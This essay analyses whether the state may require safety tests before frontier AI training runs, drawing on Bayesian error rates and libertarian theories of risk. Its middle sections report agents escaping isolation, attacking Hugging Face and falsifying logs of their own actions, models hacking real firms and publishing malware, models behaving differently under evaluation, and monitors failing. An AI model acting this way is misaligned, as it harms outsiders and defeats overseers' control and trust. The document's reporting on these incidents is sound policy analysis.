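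More runs do not help if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their tests, but they disagree about why newer models did better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models were more aware of being evaluated, in which case their good scores are weak evidence of how they would act in ordinary use. Training can cause a related problem even without such awareness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the safety benchmarks.

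A dangerous model is more likely to pass if testers make a weak effort, if it is trained further after the test, or if it recognises that it is being tested. The 80% detection rate in the sample run is therefore optimistic. Improving the detection rate does not automatically improve the false-alarm rate, or the reverse. For example, a tester who tries harder to draw out abilities will also find more of them in safe models, and more of those models will fail if the pass mark stays the same.

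### METR's review of a finished model's risks

Nobody can expect to learn more from an early test than from a thorough assessment of the finished model, done with the developer's cooperation. Anthropic's August 2026 report, one of the most detailed assessments of this kind, argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July. It based this on several claims, including that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says the company's previous report called the same risk "very low".

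In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

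The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. Better access might have resolved some of their doubts, but it did not settle matters in a second review, published two weeks later, for which Anthropic shared extensive private data. That review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning that models scored so near the top that the tests could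 no longer register progress.

The strongest reason for thinking current models safe will stop holding as models become more capable, so a regulator cannot rely on it when deciding whether to allow a training run meant to produce a more capable model. But a failure to rule out danger is not evidence of danger. With present methods, the state could rarely stop a run if it had to prove the run dangerous, and a developer could rarely start one if it had to prove the run safe. Whether a run goes ahead therefore depends largely on who bears the burden of proof, and better test scores alone will not settle that.

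Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims. Cotra's reasons are that the claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that the field has no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the investigators. This is a good argument for compulsory testing with published results, though not for stopping a project because of one bad score. Even poor tests are worth requiring, because they improve only if people run them and compare results.

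### What a failed test implies

Suppose the tests really were as good as the sample run assumes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a run is dangerous once it has failed:

P(dangerous | fails) = (0.8 × 0.0001) / (0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0016

A run that fails the test has about a 0.16% chance of being dangerous, or one in 626. Of 100,000 runs, ten would be dangerous, and eight of those would fail the test. About 5,000 of the 99,990 safe runs would also fail. A failure therefore raises the probability of danger sixteenfold, but the probability is still small because it started at only 0.01%.

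A rule that stopped every run that failed the test would stop about 625 safe runs for each dangerous one. If developers planned twenty such runs a year, the regulator would stop, on average, one safe run a year and one dangerous run every 625 years. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the chance that a run that failed the test was dangerous to about 0.8%. Perfect detection, with false alarms still at 5%, would raise it only to 0.2%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 12,500 for a run that failed the test to be as likely dangerous as safe.

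If the model failed the test, the chance of danger would still be only 0.16%, so the state could not honestly tell the company that its run was probably dangerous. Stopping the run could still be right, because even that chance may be worth acting on when the accident would cost $1 trillion. A pass would reduce the chance of danger from one in 10,000 to about one in 47,500, but it would not guarantee safety.

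The result also depends on the starting figure, which is invented. If one run in 100 were dangerous, a failure on the same test would mean a 14% chance of danger. Two officials could agree about the quality of the test and the score but disagree about what to do because they started with different views of how dangerous training is. No one has properly measured the detection and false-alarm rates either, since that would take a large collection of runs already known to be dangerous or safe. Developers can deliberately train models to misbehave and check whether their tests detect it, and Anthropic's report draws on its experience with deliberately adversarial training. But a fault that researchers have planted may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

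Defenders of mandatory testing can reasonably reply that a failed test need not lead to a ban. A doctor who sees a suspicious screening result orders another test before operating, and a regulator could likewise require a closer examination after a failure. If the second test had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent of the first test's, only about 250 of the 99,990 safe runs would fail both.

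| Rule for stopping a run | Dangerous runs stopped, of 10 | Safe runs stopped, of 99,990 | Chance that a stopped run is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one test | 8 | About 5,000 | 0.16% |
| Fails one test with 1% false alarms | 8 | About 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Fails two independent tests | 6.4 | About 250 | 2.5% |
| Fails three independent tests | 5.1 | About 12 | 29% |

The extra rounds of testing let nearly all the safe projects proceed, but they also let more of the dangerous ones through. They work only if the tests err for different reasons. Repeating the same questions would fail the same harmless models, and a model that recognised the first test would probably recognise a similar one. A second examination should therefore use different evidence, such as the training records or the developer's monitoring logs, or a new team with better tools.

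The reply justifies keeping the requirement to test, but it changes the purpose of the first test. Failing it becomes a reason to investigate, and perhaps to tighten security or pause at a checkpoint in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act's response to a poor report, a plan for corrective action followed by a second opinion, is already closer to this than to a ban. The pause would need a deadline, because an indefinite pause would stop the project based on the first test alone.

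## Harm to others as a ground for coercion

A regulator that orders a pause or tighter security after a failed test coerces a company that may never have hurt anyone. The usual defence is that the state may protect other people. In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic statement of this view, John Stuart Mill argued that the only purpose for which society may exercise power over people against their will "is to prevent harm to others". On his view, people's own good is not enough, so the state could not make a developer run tests merely to save its shareholders from a bad investment.

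The principle covers some risks as well as actual injuries. Mill held that "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public takes conduct "out of the province of liberty". He contrasted this with "merely contingent" injury, such as the loss to society when a man drinks too much but neglects no particular duty and hurts nobody else. His contingent cases involve people who mainly hurt themselves, and he includes risks to the public at large, so injury from a training run isn't merely contingent just because nobody can name the victims in advance. A developer could better argue that the risk isn't "definite", since present forecasts can't show that a particular run is dangerous and Mill doesn't say how well established a risk must be.

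Even when a risk is definite, society must still decide whether interference is justified. Mill points out that the winner of a competitive examination does the losers some damage, but society is right not to protect them from it.

### Poisons and the power to prevent

Mill accepted that governments may take precautions against crimes and accidents, but he thought this power "far more liable to be abused, to the prejudice of liberty" than the power to punish. Almost anything people do makes some crime easier, so an official who wants to restrict an activity can usually find a plausible reason. Such reasons are especially easy to find for restricting general-purpose AI, because a model that explains chemistry to students may also help a poisoner.

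Mill's test case was the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could rightly ban it. But poison also has innocent uses, so he looked for precautions that would barely hinder honest buyers. He would let the state require a warning label and a register of each buyer's name and address, the quantity sold and the stated purpose. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison expensive for everyone and sometimes impossible to get.

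Disclosure laws such as SB 53 resemble the label and register in Mill's poison example, while approval regulation is closer to the doctor's certificate. The comparison favours disclosure only up to a point, because a register deters a murderer who expects the police to trace the purchase but does much less to prevent an accident. Mill was also protecting the buyer more than the seller. He thought the state could clearly regulate producers to prevent adulteration or to protect workers in dangerous jobs. He would therefore have little sympathy for a developer that objected to paying for a test, and more for people who lost the use of a model because the state stopped it.

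Mill would also let an officer seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time for a warning. If the danger was uncertain, the officer could only warn, because nobody but the person crossing can judge whether the trip is worth the risk. That reason doesn't apply when a company's work endangers strangers, since its chief executive can't decide on their behalf that the risk is worth taking. Mill would place a special legal restriction on anyone convicted of violence while drunk. By the same reasoning, the state could impose stricter conditions on a developer whose models had broken into other companies' systems.

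### Feinberg's rule for risky conduct

Mill explains what kind of reason the state needs, but not how to decide when a danger is too great. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a rule for this in *Harm to Others* (1984). The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be to justify prohibiting the conduct. Legislators must then weigh the risk against the value of the conduct to the person who engages in it and to everyone else.

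In the sample run, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion accident has an expected loss of $100 million, the same as a 1 in 10 chance of a $1 billion accident. Feinberg didn't reduce his rule to multiplication, and a legislator could reasonably consider the trillion-dollar risk worse, because society would recover from the smaller accident more easily. The value of the conduct also matters less when the law interferes with it less. The test would cost $20 million, while stopping a safe run would destroy $2 billion in value, so the same risk might justify the test but not a prohibition.

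The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of the probability of harm. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million, a twentieth of the $2 billion value of a safe run. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion, five times the value of a safe run.

### Whether exposure to risk is itself a harm

Most training runs end without an accident, and philosophers disagree about whether exposing someone to a risk harms them if the danger never materializes. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate and happens to fire an empty chamber. Nearly everyone would agree that she did something seriously wrong. If it was wrong because she harmed her housemate, then a developer who exposes strangers to danger also harms them, even if the run causes no accident, and the harm principle applies directly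 to the developer.

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that exposing people to risk harms them because they want not to be at risk, and frustrating that desire makes them worse off. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry objects that people can want almost anything, including danger, so exposure would not harm everyone. John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, argues that counting only the desires of a fully informed person doesn't help, because someone who knew everything would know whether they would be injured, and there would be no risk left to dislike. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer this by counting the desires of someone who knows the odds but not the outcome. His own objection is that people normally want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. Someone who didn't mind being injured, because they were sure of full compensation, would have no obvious reason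 to mind the risk.

Oberdiek instead thinks exposure to risk is harmful because it reduces people's freedom to choose. A hidden trap takes away the option of walking safely across that spot, even from people who never try. Bowen replies that the sleeping housemate wasn't choosing anything, and that a risk to a baby matters although babies cannot yet make autonomous choices. Oberdiek's account also fits AI training awkwardly, because a worldwide catastrophe would threaten people whichever option they chose, whereas a trap leaves other paths open.

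Placani (2017) makes the narrower claim in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that some risks injure people's dignity by denying their moral status. But the argument covers only those who create a risk because they want the harm to happen, so it does not cover AI developers, who do not want an accident.

Bowen also objects to any theory that counts risk as a harm. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of an electric shock and another has a 25% chance, and both receive it. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm and exposure to the risk counts in proportion to the shock's probability, the first person suffers 150 units and the second 125, although they received the same shock. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of exposure, so both suffer 100. But exposure alone would have done 50 units of harm to the first person and 25 to the second, so the shock itself adds only 50 for the first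 person and 75 for the second. The same shock would then do less harm to the person who was in more danger, which is hard to believe.

Bowen's arguments are persuasive, but they don't undermine the case for regulation. Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, points out that criminal law already forbids some conduct that does not always cause harm. Drunk driving is a familiar example. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, denies that people should receive compensation for exposure to risk alone, which leaves open whether the state may prevent the exposure. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, goes further, arguing that creating a purely statistical risk should be neither a civil wrong nor a crime if both require harm. That condition is the weak point, because a law can prevent harm overall even though most of the people it restrains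 would have caused none.

Whether exposure to risk is itself a harm affects how much the state may ask of developers. If it is not, then of 10,000 developers conducting the sample run, on average 9,999 would hurt nobody, and the state would be restraining them all because it could not identify the one who would. Speed limits work the same way, and drivers tolerate them partly because driving more slowly is a small burden. A restriction that falls mostly on harmless projects should likewise burden them as little as possible.

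### How a training run could hurt an outsider

According to METR, a model can be dangerous before its release because of theft, internal use or loss of control. These dangers call for different rules. The risk of theft is a good reason to require strong security before a training run begins, but a weaker reason to limit what the model can do, because a well-guarded model poses little danger from theft however capable it is.

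A company that uses a model internally without telling anyone also exposes the public to risk without its knowledge or consent, as METR points out. But a training gate would prevent dangerous internal use only by stopping the model from being trained. Lawmakers could address this danger more precisely by setting conditions on internal use.

Loss of control can happen during the training run. A model has little opportunity to act on the outside world during pretraining, but in reinforcement learning developers often give it a computer. OpenAI disclosed in its August 2026 technical report that, during a training run in May, an agent used an outsider's exposed login credential to look for a file on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI describes no damage, but the incident shows that training can affect an outsider directly. It also suggests that inspecting a developer's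 containment matters most before the model starts using tools, which may be long after pretraining begins.

Misuse by customers is different, because it requires both the model's release and another person's decision to do harm. Mill thought that people should generally be free to advise others to do whatever the law permits. He left open whether this freedom extends to people who make a living by encouraging something harmful, such as the keeper of a gambling house. He thought the state could justifiably respond to alcohol sellers' profit from drunkenness by "imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees". He opposed a ban because legitimate customers also need the sellers. He would have licensed publicans and withdrawn the licence if disorder repeatedly resulted from a publican's connivance or incapacity.

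An AI developer should be responsible for misuse that it could foresee and prevent at reasonable cost, but not for every crime a customer commits. Its responsibility also depends on how much control it keeps. A company that publishes a model's weights should have to take more care beforehand, because it can't watch for abuse and cut off customers as it could if it ran the model only on its own servers. Customer misuse is mainly a reason to require safety testing before release rather than before training, since a company can train a model without offering it to anyone.

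### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI says the agents gained access to internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

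Hugging Face, the company attacked, announced an incident on July 16. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. An alert on June 27 had already led OpenAI's staff to agents misbehaving in an earlier round of the same test, but the staff advised that testing did not need to stop. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. Controls that apply only at release would never have covered that model, so the incident is the best evidence so far for controls that begin earlier.

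METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of the attack. They did not examine the earlier incidents from training, so OpenAI's account is the only source for the May episode. That account is credible because the company had no obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing.

In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into outside systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed. Anthropic had at first described such incidents as closer to operational failures, but the fuller assessment found that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that their targets were real. Anthropic's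 checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* notes that neither OpenAI's models nor Anthropic's would have hacked anyone without prompting. That matters for judging whether the models have dangerous aims of their own, but much less for the harm principle, which concerns harm to others. A demolition crew that knocks down the wrong house harms its owner even though the crew was told to demolish something.

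### Safety tests can endanger outsiders

The attack on Hugging Face and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during safety tests. Testers often remove a model's usual safeguards and tell it to attack something, to find out the most it can do. Testing earlier in development does not avoid this risk, because one of Anthropic's four cases involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Government testing does not avoid it either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for the exercise in which the model affected real organisations.

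A law that required more of these tests without saying how to contain them could therefore put more outsiders at risk, and the state would share responsibility for any resulting harm. The $20 million price of the test in the sample run does not include any damage it might do to others. Developers already run such tests and would know less about what they were releasing without them, so this risk is a good reason for the law to require isolated systems, live monitoring and someone with the authority to stop the test, rather than a good reason to abandon testing.

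Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. It later tested new monitors on the same behaviour, and those that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. Another type, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated. Inspectors should therefore not accept this second type of monitor as a substitute for isolation.

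### Why the break-ins say little about catastrophe

The known damage was far below what California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models coordinated, had goals beyond their task or tried to evade oversight. The OpenAI case was more worrying because its agents worked together on a large scale, and METR found that they researched ways to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they were trying to hurt people.

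The incidents also don't provide a usable accident rate. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as severe, but only 9.2 million of those records showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. Dividing four incidents by either figure would not give the chance that a more capable model causes a disaster. One of the investigators of the OpenAI case, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". That is a fair description, but we can't infer from the case how much damage the next failure will do.

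Under Feinberg's rule, moderate harm that has already happened several times justifies compulsory containment, security and incident reporting, which cost little compared with a training run. Stopping a $1 billion project requires evidence of a much more serious danger. For now, the evidence of such a danger consists mostly of arguments about what future models will be able to do.

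## Libertarian rights and the imposition of risk

Feinberg's rule lets legislators weigh the risk a developer imposes against the value of its work. Many libertarians reject this weighing because they think nobody may override a person's rights for a larger total benefit. An accident that destroyed a stranger's house would violate the stranger's rights, but it is much harder to say whether imposing a 1 in 10,000 chance of that accident would too.

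Libertarians can't plausibly hold that every risk violates the rights of the person exposed to it, or that no risk does. On the first view, nobody could drive to work without violating someone's rights. Sobel (2013), in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, points out that even lighting a fire would be wrong without the consent of everyone the smoke might reach, since it might slightly irritate their skin. The second view implies that a man who played Russian roulette on passing strangers would wrong only the ones he shot. A libertarian who wants to avoid both results has to separate the risks people must put up with from those they may forcibly prevent.

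### Why paying for the damage is not enough

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known attempt in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictures each person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with that person's consent. One possible rule would let people cross without consent if they paid full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the crossing had not happened. A developer might like this rule because it would let the developer train any model it wanted and pay compensation after an accident.

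One trouble is that people who cross a boundary sometimes get away with it. If G is what they stand to gain and p is the chance that someone catches them, crossing still pays on average when

p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G

Here C is the compensation, D is the distress of arrest and trial, and E is the cost of the investigation. Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by taking a shortcut in security, and the victims had a 10% chance of tracing the resulting theft of a model back to the company. The company would expect to profit unless C + D + E exceeded $18 billion.

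Even if victims always caught the culprit, the rule would divide the gains unfairly. If a company would pay up to $100 for permission to do something to you, and you would accept as little as $10, a negotiated price would fall between the two. Full compensation gives you only the $10 that makes up for your loss, and the company keeps the other $90. Nozick calls the negotiated price "market compensation", and he thinks the best way to discover it is to let the two sides negotiate.

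Nozick finds the argument from fear more interesting. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger says, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," the same person will spend the month afraid. The stranger compensates only the people whose arms he breaks, so the others get nothing for their fear. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding acts that people would dread even with payment guaranteed. This doesn't include taking someone's car for a while and paying for the inconvenience.

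Keeping training runs secret would not remove this fear, because people would still know that the law allowed secret runs. But fear is a weak justification for requiring safety tests before training. A small enough chance of harm may frighten nobody, and Nozick admits that people who grew up among frequent dangers might learn to tolerate them. If the justification depended on fear, a dangerous run could become permissible merely because the press had stopped covering the risk.

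Forbidding every boundary crossing without prior consent would be too strict. Sometimes an activity will injure somebody, but nobody can tell whom, or asking all the possible victims would cost more than the activity is worth. Nozick would allow some of these activities if the benefits were great, the activity aroused no fear and the victims were compensated, though he concedes he has no precise rule for how great the benefits must be. A training run is an extreme case of the consent problem because the possible victims include nearly everyone.

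### Where tolerable risk ends

The sample run's expected loss of $100 million comes to about 29 cents per person when divided among 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States. A rights theory could include a threshold, so that a risk violates someone's rights once the expected harm to that person reaches a certain value. The natural threshold is the smallest certain harm that violates a right. Libertarians in the tradition of John Locke hold that stealing even a penny violates a right, so their threshold would be at most a penny, and the sample run's expected harm to each person is about 29 times that. Many chemical plants would exceed the threshold too. Nozick could not find a principled place to put the threshold, and he knew of no satisfactory theory without one.

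He was left with three ways to treat a risky act. The law can forbid and punish it even if it hurts nobody. It can permit the act if the person responsible compensates those who are actually hurt. Or it can permit the act if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk, hurt or not.

Paying only those who are hurt won't work for the sample run, because the firm has $50 billion and the accident would cost $1 trillion. The victims would get at most five cents for each dollar they lost. Nozick saw this problem and asked, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" He also saw a problem with forbidding risky acts to everyone who can't cover the worst outcome. Such a law would punish many people who would never have harmed anyone, and many ordinary acts carry some risk of harm that the person couldn't pay for.

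Paying everyone exposed has a different flaw, which is that the payments may not cover the losses from a disaster. Nozick suggests that people could pool these payments to compensate the unlucky. That works for many small, independent risks, such as those from thousands of drivers. But a single training run would add only $100 million to the pool, one ten-thousandth of what the accident would cost. It would take about 10,000 harmless runs to cover one disaster, and the disaster might happen before then.

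The legal scholar Charles Fried offered a way to avoid payments altogether. As Nozick reports it, people would willingly let others impose normal risks of death on them in exchange for the right to impose similar risks themselves. Driving fits this bargain well, because most people who might be run over also drive. Training a frontier model doesn't, because only a few companies will ever be able to impose a similar risk in return.

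### The epileptic driver and the dangerous factory

If the state forbids a risky activity, it may owe something to the people it stops. Nozick describes an epileptic who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. A ban makes other road users safer, but it leaves the epileptic paying for taxis in a society built around cars. Under his principle of compensation, Nozick argues that the people made safer must make up for that disadvantage.

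Nozick does not think everyone who is forbidden to impose a risk is owed compensation. You owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, and the residents near a factory owe its owner nothing for refusing to let him use a cheap but very dangerous process. A person forbidden to drive loses an ordinary activity and is left below the normal position in society, whereas the factory owner loses only his most profitable option and has others.

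A frontier developer looks much more like the factory owner. If a regulator refused permission for the sample run, the firm would still have $50 billion and could sell its existing models or train a safer one. On Nozick's principle, the public would owe it little or nothing, even if the run would have been safe and worth $2 billion. A small laboratory with no other business would have a better claim, since Nozick thinks people might deserve compensation if a ban removed their only way of earning a living. Even then, it could claim only for the disadvantage the ban caused. It couldn't demand the sum that frightened neighbours would have paid it to hold off, because people who buy relief from a danger the seller created end up no better off than if there had been no danger.

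Nozick thinks it fairest that those who benefit from flights bear the cost of airport noise. The airline could, for example, soundproof nearby houses and then pay for any remaining loss in their value. A $20 million test, like soundproofing, reduces the burden on outsiders, in this case the burden of a training run, so the developer should pay for it and can pass the cost on to its customers.

The weak point is that the result depends on how the activity is described. Playing Russian roulette can also be described as having fun, and Nozick admits that almost any two actions can count as the same or different depending on how they are classified. A developer could say that it is only running calculations on its own machines, which nearly everyone is free to do. Right-to-compute laws tend to treat the activity this way. Nozick's remedy is to ask whether the ban puts someone below the normal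 position in society, but he never worked out a theory of when it does.

The principle was also supposed to discourage needless bans. People won't impose a ban if compensating those it disadvantages would cost them more than they gain from it. Suppose the sample run fails its test and the chance of an accident rises to 0.16%. Stopping the run is then worth about $1.6 billion, or $4.70 to each of 340 million people. If they had to compensate the company for its full $2 billion loss, at $5.88 each, they would let the run proceed. But a rich company can claim little or nothing under the principle, so voters could stop its runs without paying for the loss. Nozick's principle therefore offers less protection against overcautious regulators than libertarians might expect.

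### The overt act

The economist Murray Rothbard (1982) rejected this whole approach in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*. He thought the law should forbid only physical invasion of another person's body or property, and that nobody may use force in advance unless the other side has begun an overt act that threatens an imminent invasion. You may shoot a man who draws a gun and points it at you, but not one who frowns at you from across the street, however frightened you are. Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, quotes Rothbard's requirement that the threat be "palpable, immediate, and direct".

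Starting a training run fails this test. The developer is using its own computers, and any invasion lies months away and will probably never happen. Rothbard approvingly quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who wrote that an act must be "more than 'risky'" before anyone may use force against it. Barnett also required that the act aim at a crime, but he later withdrew that condition. Force against a developer that meant no harm can therefore be justified, but only if the developer has begun an invasion.

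Rothbard also puts the whole burden of proof on the accuser. When it is unclear whether someone is committing aggression, he thinks it "far better to let an aggressive act slip through" than to coerce an innocent person. He thinks even civil cases should require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for criminal trials, and calls a 51% likelihood of guilt barely better than chance. A failed test that leaves a 99.84% chance that the run is safe would fall far short of that standard.

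Rothbard's rule also limits what counts as damage. If a rival brings out a better razor blade, the older maker's business loses value, but Rothbard says the maker has no right to that value because it depends on what other people choose to buy. By the same reasoning, nobody could stop a training run because the model might take their job. If the trillion-dollar cost of the accident consisted mostly of lost wages and falling share prices, a libertarian would not count most of it as damage.

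The break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, was an overt act, because OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computer system. On Rothbard's view, Hugging Face could have used force to repel them, and under the strict liability he favours, OpenAI would owe damages however careful it had been. He could accept an order to shut down agents during an attack, at least from a private protection agency, since he was an anarchist, but he could not accept a rule requiring developers to show in advance that an attack was unlikely.

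This rule has the advantage that officials can't easily stretch it. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes Rothbard's warning that once force is allowed against risky activities, "the sky is the limit". Warren adds that Nozick invites this by letting a protection agency forbid methods of private justice that it lacks the information to judge, as well as those it knows to be risky. Legislators who applied the same standard to AI could stop nearly every frontier training run, because METR found that even a detailed report on finished models was far from ruling out misalignment.

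Rothbard's rule leaves some people defenceless, however. Self-defence at the last moment helps only if the victim can see the danger coming and has time to act, and someone asleep on another continent has neither warning nor time. Rothbard replies that life is always risky. Making people wait for an overt act exposes them to attackers, but it also protects them from nervous neighbours who might attack first. He thinks nobody can say which danger is greater, because each person experiences risk differently. That is hard to accept, because he also approves of voluntary insurance, and insurers could not set premiums without comparing risks.

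Warren, who shares many of Rothbard's views, tries to repair the rule by dropping thresholds of probability and asking whether someone has begun what people ordinarily call an aggressive action. An armed robber entering a house has begun one, but known robbers meeting for pizza have not, even though their meeting makes a robbery more likely. Warren concedes in a footnote that this test would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. A training run is more like a dangerous experiment than a robbery, so the test does not clearly cover it either.

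Some natural-rights theorists make an exception for catastrophe. Warren imagines a Professor Evil who builds a machine that can destroy reality at the press of a button, and accepts that people may kill a mad scientist to save the world. Nozick left open whether rights give way in such cases. The exception might justify halting a training run if a checkpoint test found strong evidence of impending disaster. It could hardly justify a routine requirement to pass tests before training, because most runs offer no such evidence.

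### Smoke and danger

Railton (2003), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that Lockean theories of rights are too strict about pollution and may be too lax about risks that never lead to damage. The second failing should trouble libertarians who say their theory expresses respect for persons, since someone who gambles with other people's lives shows them little respect, even if no one is harmed.

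It is strange to forbid every physical invasion but allow people to impose risks until harm begins. Suppose a data centre has a gas turbine whose exhaust drifts into the neighbours' lungs. *Libertarianism and Pollution* compares blowing smoke at someone with clubbing them, and finds that both are harmful physical invasions, different only in degree. If libertarians forbid invasion absolutely, the neighbours can shut down the turbine. Yet if a model being trained in the same building had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, they could do nothing about it unless the catastrophe began. Calling the exhaust too slight to count doesn't help much because, as Econlib notes, any factory owner could say the same, and the principle offers no clear way to decide who is right.

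Eric Mack, another libertarian philosopher, responds in *Elbow Room for Rights* (2015) to the objection that libertarian rights are too strict. He argues that rights exist to let people live in their own ways, so they shouldn't be defined so strictly that ordinary life becomes impossible. If everyone had a right against even a wisp of smoke, nobody could cook dinner. This is a good reason to tolerate bonfires and cars. It is a much weaker reason to exempt frontier developers from testing, since people can still live as they choose if a handful of companies must pass a test before training their largest models.

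Mack has also questioned how Nozick handles risk. As Warren reports, Mack thinks Nozick starts by treating rights as boundaries, which others must not cross without consent, but slips into treating them as liabilities, which others may cross if they pay. The difference matters for a training gate. If people's rights are boundaries, a developer that imposes a serious risk without their agreement wrongs them, and the state may stop it. If their rights are liabilities, the developer may proceed as long as it can pay, so the firm's $50 billion in assets matters as much as the safety of its model.

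### Adding to a collective risk

In *A Libertarian Case for Mandatory Vaccination* (2018), the libertarian philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have an enforceable duty not to join in collectively imposing undue risk on others. He therefore rejects the excuse that one unvaccinated person adds very little to the danger of an epidemic. It would be wrong to join a firing squad that was about to shoot an innocent child, even if the child would die anyway. An AI developer might offer a similar excuse, admitting that frontier training is dangerous but saying that its own run makes little difference because competitors will carry on regardless.

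The argument suits an industry in which each company uses the others' conduct to excuse its own. The sample run has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, but if developers carried out twenty runs like it every year, the chance of at least one accident in a decade would be about 2%. However, Brennan's case for vaccination depends on solid evidence that the collective risk is high and that a vaccine reduces it cheaply and safely. Neither is as well established for AI training and its tests. The duty he defends supports requiring every developer to take precautions known to work, such as securing the weights and isolating agents from the internet, but it doesn't show that a company must pass a test of doubtful accuracy.

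Nozick had noticed a related problem with acts that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Banning all of them is needlessly strict, so somebody has to choose which may continue. He argues that no protection agency has the right to choose, because its only powers are the rights its clients have given it, and no client had that right. Those who want to carry on could agree to share out a limited number of permits, perhaps at random and perhaps with a right to sell them, but each would gain by staying out while the others cut back. This is a stronger objection to a cap on computation like the one in California's SB 27 than to a gate based on each project's own danger.

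### Paying people in advance

Nate Soares, an AI researcher who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, has proposed that developers buy "apocalypse insurance". Ordinary liability insurance pays out after the damage, which would help no one if everyone died. Soares would have the developer pay each person now for exposing them to the risk, much as an airline might pay a tiny sum to everyone living under its flight path. If a company can't afford to pay, he regards going ahead as a form of theft. His proposal is a version of Nozick's third option, in which the payment goes to everyone exposed.

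Soares presents this as what libertarian principles imply, and does not expect any country to adopt it. He advocates a worldwide halt enforced by governments, because he thinks only states could organise one.

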